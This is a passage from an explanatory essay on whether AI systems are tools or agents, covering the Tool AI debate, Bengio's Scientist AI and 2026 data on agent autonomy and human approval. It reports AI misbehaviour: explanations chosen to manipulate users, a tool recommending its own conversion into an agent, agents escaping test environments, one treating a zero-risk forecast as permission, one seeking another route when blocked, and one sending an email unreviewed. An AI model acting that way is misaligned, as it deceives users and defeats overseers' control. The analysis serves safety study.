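Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong if it means that all frames are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the road is the right frame for a police officer deciding whether to issue a ticket. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will work around an obstacle should choose a frame that includes the obstacle and the agent's response to it. Describing the agent as a fixed rule may be accurate, but it doesn't answer that question.

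### Degrees of agency

If agency comes in degrees, we don't have to put every machine into one of two classes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy (how far the system can act without direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
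|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that no single ranking fits all four systems. The car has more autonomy than the chatbot but can do fewer kinds of task.

The scores also depend on what a system has access to. A language model that can only chat affects the world through the people who read its answers, but it can do much more if its developers let it run commands. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing a system each time someone deploys it in a new way, so our chatbot and our coding agent could have different profiles even if they used the same model.

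The scales can give odd results. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment that is, and a system with limited effects on the physical world scores 3. A thermostat seems to fit that description, so it would score higher than ChatGPT-3.5 and the same as Claude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy scores as rough guides that need refinement. In any case, adding up the four scores is not a sound way to decide how much of an agent something is.

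Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its environment, its own state and its options
2. having goals and using its resources to pursue them
3. estimating the value of each option
4. choosing between options
5. planning and monitoring a series of actions
6. learning when results differ from expectations
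7. doing all this without outside control

A light switch with a motion sensor has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts work when the floor gets dusty has enough of them that Chai and Railton accept it as a very limited kind of agent. A speck of dust might follow the same path, but only because a draught blew it. Our thermostat is closer to the light switch, and our coding agent has all seven to at least some degree.

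Chai and Railton note that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents, which are free only to choose sub-goals and plans. This raises a problem with defining a tool as something with no purposes "of its own", because the phrase could mean purposes that the system thought of or purposes that it pursues. The coding agent thought of few purposes itself, since the company wanted the payment page, but it pursues at least one. Similarly, a locksmith has the goal of opening the door even though she doesn't choose which customers get locked out.

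Sub-goals also make the first meaning less clear. To get the payment page working, the coding agent might decide to update code that another team uses. The update serves the company's purpose, but the agent chose it, and nobody at the company asked for it or knew it would happen.

### The user as the only agent

The philosopher David Holtgrave accepts that people can describe AI as an agent, but asks what they gain by it. In *An Agent or a Tool?* (Holtgrave, 2025), he argues that humans still do the same things as before, by different means. If a person's actions fully explain an event, we don't need to add a second, weaker agent.

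In one thought experiment, a painter buys a robot that paints on command. At first the results often surprise her, but she learns to give more precise instructions and eventually knows what to expect and how to get the picture she wants. Gallery visitors who lack this knowledge complain that the robot made the painting. To the painter, the robot is just another tool, like a brush.

Holtgrave concludes that we see a machine as an agent when we don't know how to use it properly. If you burn your hair by trying to dry it with a toaster, you shouldn't blame the toaster's intentions. He anticipates the objection that nobody understands what happens inside a modern AI system, and replies that a photographer can master a camera without understanding its physics. An unpredictable result doesn't require a second agent either, since someone who throws dice to make a work of art is still its only author.

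This is a good argument about who made the painting, but a weaker argument that the machine isn't an agent, because something can be an agent even if you know how to get what you want from it. A conductor who has worked with a violinist for twenty years may know exactly how she will play a phrase and how to get her to play it differently, but the violinist is still an agent.

The painter's knowledge may even include knowledge of goals. Someone who is good at directing a coding agent learns to state the goal clearly, mention the constraints, and expect the agent to find a way, rather than memorising which output follows each input. She is taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and she gets better at it with experience.

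Kenton and colleagues' test also works for an engineer who understands every part of a system, because the engineer can still change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its policy changes.

Holtgrave also explains what makes something a tool, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A hammer is a tool because of its place among other things. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for building walls. We can't tell that a hammer is a tool from its shape and weight, or even from how someone uses it alone, since people also open bottles with hammers. AI becomes a tool in the same way when, for example, doctors use it to make diagnoses, which they use to choose treatments. Holtgrave concedes that on this account one thing can be both an agent and a tool, as a labourer on a building site may be.

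### Agents in the role of tools

Holtgrave's concession matters because it separates two questions. Whether something has a goal depends on how it behaves or how it is organised. Whether it has the role of a tool depends on what people use it for. The resident, the person with the wine stain and the company all use their machines as tools, but the accounts of agency give very different results for the three:

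| Account | Thermostat | Chatbot answering one question | Coding agent working for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on beliefs and desires | No, unless "belief" means very little | Disputed | Disputed |
| Worth predicting from the intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Maintains itself and generates its own norms | No | No | No |
| Goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule | About equal | Unclear from one answer | Yes |
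| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | No | Only if the question mentions the effects | Yes, if it can observe them |

When the coding agent builds the payment page, it serves the company's purposes, as a tool should. By the last two tests in the table, it also has a purpose of its own, if pursuing a goal is enough to make that goal the agent's. It is therefore an agent that people use as a tool, like the look-out on Aristotle's ship.

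So step 4 doesn't hold as a general rule. A machine could have no authority over anyone and no moral worth, and still pass Kenton and colleagues' test. None of the tests depends on a machine's rank or name, and passing them doesn't make it a legal agent. Holden Karnofsky proposed Tool AI, a kind of advanced AI that reports options and leaves every action to people. This restricts what a system may do, but a system that obeyed the restriction could still choose its reports to achieve a goal.

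The tests can also fail to separate a machine from its user. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person. Both have exactly the same goal, but at the start only the person knows what she prefers. Their method wrongly treats the two as a single agent because it groups decisions by the goals they serve.

An experimenter could test whether a machine serves its user or only the task by making the two conflict. Halfway through the day, the company could tell the coding agent that it now wants a booking form instead of a payment page. If the agent starts on the form, its behaviour fits the goal of doing what the company wants. If it understands the message but carries on with the payment page, it was pursuing the page itself. Before the message, nobody could have told from the agent's work which goal it had.

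## The argument that tools are easier to control

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that wanted to make advanced AI safe. He complained that the group assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He proposed Tool AI as an alternative in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

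Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which he called "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can change the settings and get another. He argued that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick her.

He preferred tools because people can look at what a tool proposes before anything happens. This argument doesn't depend on ranking machines below people or on the word "artificial".

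### Two procedures

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share their first step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user the result, including the action, its likely effects and other good options | Carry out the action |

In the earlier example of the payment page, an agent would write the code and put the page online. A tool would tell the company's programmer what to change and what would probably happen, and she would decide whether to make the change.

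A programmer can turn such an agent into a tool by replacing step 2, as long as the code separates calculating from acting. Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software separates them. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top candidate answers with a score for each.

He thought tools should be "our default picture" of advanced AI, partly because practically all software already ran as a tool and kept surpassing people at new tasks. His other reason was an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring options before acting on any of them.

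Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. One was that a tool might have to act to gather the data it needs. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, much as a doctor recommends a scan. Another was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He thought anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

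The critics found problems in both steps of the tool's procedure. Step 1 already searches for the highest-scoring action, and step 2 requires the program to select what people see.

### Good advice is hard to specify

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied later that year. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from 2023, summarises two of his points: Tool AI is "nontrivial", and it isn't obviously how people should or will build advanced AI. His argument that it is nontrivial goes roughly like this:

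1. A hard problem has far too many possible plans to check them all, so the program must search selectively. The plan it finds then depends on how it searches as well as on the goal.
2. To be useful, the program must also work out what its user wants, predict what each plan would do, and explain the result.
3. Its designers must therefore define a good explanation precisely enough for a program to produce one.
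4. The obvious definitions reward the wrong thing.
5. So designing a safe adviser involves many of the same problems as designing a safe agent.

The Rubik's Cube illustrates the first premise. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are always enough.

For the fourth premise, imagine a program that scores its explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs turn out to be. It could score well by announcing that a bank is about to fail, because customers who hear this will withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it instead scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it will rate a lie that gets the user to do the right thing above a truth that discourages her from doing it.

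Even an honest explanation may not help a person judge a tool's plan. If Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to check. Someone who approves a plan she can't judge is trusting the machine, even though the decision is officially hers.

Karnofsky could reply that Google Maps doesn't choose its explanations for their effects. It draws every route the same way, and drivers can read maps. This is a good answer for routes, but a plan with thousands of steps has to be summarized, and someone has to decide what to leave out. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against a general adviser than against a tool with a narrow job. He accepted that an adviser might be the best design, but thought that choosing it would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

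He also disputed the claim about existing software. Cars adjust the fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that prompts them for input, so it seems more typical than it is.

### The best plan may be to use an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on the tool's summaries of its plans. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Its list might include both curing all diseases and killing everyone, and people would choose the cures. But a real plan would consist of emails, payments and computer commands, and people would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what it amounted to. Comparing summaries wouldn't show them which were honest, because they wouldn't know what the plans really were. They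 could test the tool on small problems with known answers, but good summaries of those wouldn't guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole world.

Armstrong added another argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014):

1. The tool looks for the plan that best achieves a goal with the resources its user has.
2. One of those resources is the tool itself.
3. For most goals, a very capable AI that acts by itself will do better than people who follow its advice.
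4. So the best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent.

Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want anything. It only has to rank plans correctly.

One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do something and then stop will stop. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can be to turn the tool into an agent.

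Designers can most easily avoid this conclusion by making the second premise false. Google Maps searches only for routes along roads, and none of those routes involves Google Maps driving the car. But a tool that searches plans of every kind will include itself among the available resources unless someone excludes it. The third premise was speculative in 2014 but is now true of some ordinary jobs. If someone asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to add a payment page, it might reasonably recommend a coding agent.

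That recommendation would be honest, and the company could turn it down. The problem Armstrong describes threatens safety mainly when the plan is also badly summarised, because people might then agree to it without realising that it creates an agent. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

### Agents may earn more and learn faster

Even if tools are safer, people might not use them for long, as the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

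One economic argument is that keeping people in a process limits how much machines can speed it up. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, a trading system in which people account for half of the delay can become at most twice as fast.

The person's share of the total time also grows as the machine gets faster. If a machine takes nine hours to prepare a plan and a person takes one hour to check it, skipping the check saves only 10% of the time. If a later machine prepares the plan in one minute, the check takes up 60 of the 61 minutes, and a competitor who skips it will be about 60 times as fast.

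Eventually the person may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The other argument is that agents learn better because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine has to find a material's melting point, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If someone gives it results for random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. If it picks the temperatures itself and halves the remaining range each time, it will need only ten. Similarly, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain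 hardly any successes. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

An agent can also give advice when acting wouldn't help, so Gwern infers that the best agent will always be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

The learning argument is a weaker objection to Tool AI than the economic one, because it relies on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern's examples include a program that chooses which part of a picture to examine or which example to study next. A program can do these things without sending an email or spending money, so a tool could get many of the benefits of choosing its data while people still approved everything it did in the outside world. It couldn't get all of them, because some knowledge comes only from trying things out in the world.

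Yudkowsky and Armstrong mainly dispute that tools are safe, while Gwern mainly disputes that they would last under competition. Better explanations would help with safety but wouldn't stop a faster competitor. Regulation requiring human approval would deal with the competitor, but it wouldn't help people understand what they were approving. Gwern's economic argument also bears on safety, because people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

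Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He added that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. In a shorter account, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he wrote that he had once guessed the tool-agent distinction was why so few experts seemed worried about advanced AI, but had come to believe that no field had the relevant expertise.

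In 2023, one participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which mostly answered questions. But the participant thought Gwern was winning, because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Companies now sell agents widely, so tools have not remained the default in the way Karnofsky expected.

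### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler made the opposite prediction in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises him as arguing that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many services each do a limited task, and some of them design and train new services. Together they could do everything a single general agent could, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

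To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another might propose molecules, and a third might plan a trial. Each would have a fixed budget and stop when it finished. People could check what one service passed to the next, or give two services the same question and compare the answers.

But a company could save time by letting each service start the next one automatically. The whole chain might then pursue a goal, even if no single service did. Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on where the observer draws the boundary, so an inspector who examined the services separately could miss the agent.

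Drexler's prediction about narrow systems also looks weaker than it did in 2019, because general models now do many kinds of work. His advice on control still partly applies, since a company can give a general model one limited task with a budget and a deadline.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a very intelligent system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the ability to act on the world). They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" is also supposed to have very limited affordances. It explains what people have observed and estimates how likely things are.

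Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed design. Its main part, the Predictor, takes a question and returns a probability. The design has three stages:

1. **Label the evidence.** Software rewrites almost every text as a record that someone said something. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
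2. **Train the Predictor to explain the evidence.** One possible explanation for a claim is that it is true. Others are that the speaker was lying or mistaken. The Predictor learns to give each explanation a probability.
3. **Check each answer before releasing it.** Separate code asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from copying people. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, including writing by people who lie or fear death. The Predictor should instead treat such writing as evidence about the people who wrote it.

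The training target for an answer *y* to a question *x* is the conditional probability P₀(*y* | *x*, D), where P₀ is the probability before seeing any evidence and D is the evidence. The starting assumptions and the evidence determine this number, so a perfect Predictor couldn't choose an answer for its effects. Developers also must not reward the Predictor for anything that happens after people use its answers, or choose between versions of it on that basis. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. The Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training doesn't favour one effect over another.

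The check in the third stage compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% if it answers and 1% if it stays silent. The odds are then 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so answering makes them 11 times higher. If the designers had set the limit at a fivefold increase, the system would withhold the answer.

### Why the Predictor might still be dangerous

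Training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

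The proof doesn't show that R and C are small. The paper argues that R is small because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few Predictors would happen to do this. It argues that C is small because training has no direct reason to favour those few. Both arguments are plausible, but R and C depend on how developers build and train the actual system.

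Some predictions also affect what they predict. If "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true once announced, the evidence doesn't determine which one to announce. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the Predictor about an imaginary world in which its answer has no influence. The newer design leaves the choice to the code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the problem of multiple answers then moves from the Predictor to that code. Someone still has to make the choice, but people can inspect it more easily there.

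The Predictor might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words. It is supposed to give its reasons as statements and estimate the probability that each is true, and training penalises reasons that are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it for plans and carrying them out. The 2025 paper proposes using another copy to block dangerous requests, and says technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, and any agent that includes the Predictor.

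Finally, Gwern's economic argument applies to this design as it does to other tools. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build powerful agents anyway, and one of their answers is to have a Scientist AI check those agents' proposed actions. An automatic check would take less time than a human one, but the checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked, and companies would have to pay for both.

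### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't describe a finished system. It states what the labelling software must do but doesn't give a complete method. It also says that developers should train the Predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. Adapting one would be useful only as an experiment. The 2025 plan did include a quicker version, in which developers would adapt an existing model to make a safety check.

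In July 2026, LawZero (2026), Bengio's research organisation, announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI. The announcement gave no test results.

Other researchers have tested predictive safety checks on current agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it had met every condition for proceeding. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent controls so that safety doesn't depend on one prediction.

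### Where the safety comes from

Google Maps seems safe because it has no goals, it can't drive the car, and the driver decides whether to follow the route. Other systems may have only one or two of these safeguards, and each can fail.

If a system has no goals, it won't work against people even when nobody is watching it. But it is hard to verify that a system has no goals, because formal tests of agency can miss goals the experimenter didn't think to test for. Training may produce a goal nobody intended, and users can add one later. A system without goals can also do harm by mistake, as when a medical program recommends ten times the right dose.

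Lack of means is easier to check, since an engineer can list the accounts and machines a program can use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A program that only gives advice has more power than that if people follow the advice. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that its directions change traffic patterns and may make congestion worse. The restriction also ends if someone decides the program would be more useful with more access, such as to the company's email.

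Human approval can stop a harmful act whether or not the system has goals. It works only if the person understands the proposal, has time to consider it and is free to refuse. If a coding agent takes 400 steps in a day, a programmer who spends 30 seconds on each will need three hours and twenty minutes to review them. After 300 harmless steps, she will probably not read the next one very carefully. She could do better by reviewing only the steps that are hard to undo, such as charging customers, but she would have to know in advance which steps those are.

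A company that wants a payment page has to give its coding agent a goal, because it is paying the agent to pursue one. It can still deny the agent access to customer records and require a programmer to approve the page before it goes live. It can take either precaution without first deciding whether the machine is a tool or an agent.

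## What deployed systems and their users show

In Karnofsky's distinction, a tool shows its results to a person, and an agent acts on them. Companies now record when their software waits for a person and when it goes ahead. Researchers have also studied which jobs people will hand over to software, and whether those people care if it counts as a tool or a colleague.

### What agents have the means to do

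Software developers also use "tool" to mean a function that a model can call, such as one that searches a calendar or sends an email. Having tools in this sense doesn't settle whether an AI agent is itself a tool.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 of these functions. Developers had published them on two websites, GitHub and Smithery, between November 2024 and February 2026. They all follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Stein divided them by what they do directly:

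- **Perception tools** read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- **Reasoning tools** analyse something, as a calculator or a planning program does.
- **Action tools** change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

A language model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. Karnofsky's Tool AI could use the perception and reasoning tools, but the action tools would make it an agent unless a person approved each use.

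| Kind | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Packages that let agents make payments were still few, but they increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

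Published tools are an indirect measure of use because anyone can publish a tool that nobody wants. Downloads are a better measure, but they count installations, not calls. An agent might read a hundred files before it edits one, so the 65% doesn't mean that agents spend 65% of their time acting. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and had to assume that installing a package meant using every tool in it once. The figures also leave out companies' private tools and services that need no download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

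The trend is still large enough to show that people increasingly give these systems the means to act. It doesn't show that the systems have goals, since a thermostat can act too. It also doesn't show how closely people supervise them, because a user can let an agent send email but insist on approving every message.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became slightly shorter. A coding agent that worked alone all day, like the one building the payment page, would have been very unusual.

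The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it harder work, and that models could have worked alone for longer than users let them.

Later figures suggest that users are giving agents longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June 2026. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users in May had given Codex a task of over an hour.

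Those hours measure how long a person would need, and the agent may need far less. Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* reports actual running time from the Codex research. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was 71 hours in one day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. These daily totals don't measure how long any agent ran without human input. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use of Codex, and few other workplaces resemble theirs.

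### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and command, unless users turned this off. With approval on, the program proposes a command and waits, much like Karnofsky's tool; otherwise it runs the command without asking. The model and the task are the same either way, so the setting determines which of Karnofsky's two procedures, tool or agent, the program follows.

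People used automatic approval more as they gained experience. In Anthropic's usage data, those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, but the data don't show whether experienced users caught the mistakes that mattered.

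Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude classified the actions from limited records, so the percentages are estimates.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that on several plans an automated check would replace manual review by default. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, Claude looks for another route. Anthropic says that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That may well be true, but users who rely on the check are trusting one automated system to supervise another. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got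 out of test environments, so assigning a system a limited role doesn't guarantee control over it.

### Which actions people want to approve

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to do five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots, but none had used an agent with such broad abilities. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5:

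| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students used the same agent throughout, but how much control they wanted depended on what it did. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret letting the agent act even though it did the job competently. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them.

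The stakes alone can't explain the ratings. Few people wanted the agent to ask first about the assignment, even though submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade. But the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. In Karnofsky's terms, it worked as a tool on the assignment and as an agent on the email.

Pochampally and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the agent went beyond what the students had authorised, because the task was to write *and send* an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The students seem to have wanted to approve the task first and then separately approve sending the email, which they couldn't undo. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may have come from its quality.

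A larger survey found similar differences between tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, questioned 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 45 that covered nine areas of life, which produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it:

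| Amount | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Everyone read the same definition of an AI agent, a program that can independently interpret inputs, make decisions and act to achieve goals set by its user. They wanted no automation in 31.8% of ratings for mental health and emotional support, but in only 10.4% for travel, which suggests that the category alone did not determine what they would delegate. People who trusted the agent more with a task wanted it to do more, and people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less.

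Communication had the most support for full automation, at 25.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the students' reaction to the email. People may worry less about a message they imagine an agent sending than about one they have just watched it send. The survey also covered several kinds of communication, some of which may have seemed less risky than writing to a professor.

People who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In about a quarter of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked both for help and for the AI to do things by itself. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. But people explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision in only 8.8% of answers. Others may have taken this for granted, since nobody asked them directly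 whether they wanted a veto.

People who agree that humans should control AI may mean different things by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares 698 discussion threads from two Reddit communities in early 2026. OpenClaw users discussed permissions, costs and how to undo mistakes. The community discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was more concerned with whether to trust agents' posts and who was responsible for them. A spending limit would help OpenClaw users but do little to address the Moltbook community's concerns.

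### Tool or teammate

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Over five months, "Team Agent" scheduled meetings, reported software bugs and summarised discussions, often without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately included both enthusiasts and critics.

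Team Agent's developers gave it a friendly manner so that people would treat it as a teammate and not merely a tool, but only some users did. One team gave it a name and called it "she". Another participant said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human," and compared it to ordinary coding software.

How users classified the system also didn't determine what they wanted from it. The participant who refused to call it a teammate was a manager who could see the value of an agent that would point out a manager's bad behaviour when no colleague dared to, something most people don't want from a tool like a spreadsheet.

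Qadri and colleagues argue that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" is too simple. They think of a tool as something that waits for a person to start it and decide what it should do. Team Agent doesn't fit that description, since it turned casual brainstorming into documents nobody wanted and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It isn't a teammate either, because it can't feel embarrassed about such things and has no reputation to lose. They propose treating it as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor".

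They are right that neither word describes the agent well, though "tool" fits better if it means only that people use the agent for their own purposes. The new term doesn't indicate how much freedom the agent should have, but their practical advice does. They recommend giving the agent separate permissions, marking what it has done, making its changes easy to undo, and letting it do more as it proves reliable. This advice would make sense whatever the agent was called. Some teams had already started the agent on small internal tasks, as they would a new employee.

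How developers present an agent may affect how people feel about it. Several participants felt that Team Agent was watching them, although it collected and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems. Qadri and colleagues attribute this to its teammate persona combined with its active part in conversations. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to give some teams the same agent with a plainer persona.

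### What writers say a "tool" does

Academic writing is another place to check whether a label controls how people think. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 works on generative AI in higher education, dating from November 2022 to August 2026. It classified each work by how it mainly presented AI, then counted phrases in which a verb of action closely followed AI, as in "AI generates feedback".

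| Main presentation of AI | Works | Descriptions of AI acting, per 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 146 | 119.2 |
| Proxy that does a student's work | 46 | 89.1 |
| Conversation partner | 48 | 87.5 |
| Part of an institution's infrastructure | 126 | 75.4 |

The "tool" texts had the most of these descriptions, although they should have had the fewest if calling AI a tool made writers think of it as passive. Poudyal's explanation is that people describe a tool by listing what it can do.

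This is limited evidence against the idea that calling AI a tool determines how a writer thinks about it. The counts measure how active AI sounds, but a writer can say that a corkscrew removes corks without believing that it has goals. These writers may have regarded AI as a tool with no goals all along. The counts also come from a simple rule about nearby words, and the "tool" works may have differed from the rest in subject as well as in label. At the least, readers can't tell what a writer thinks AI can do from the word "tool" alone.

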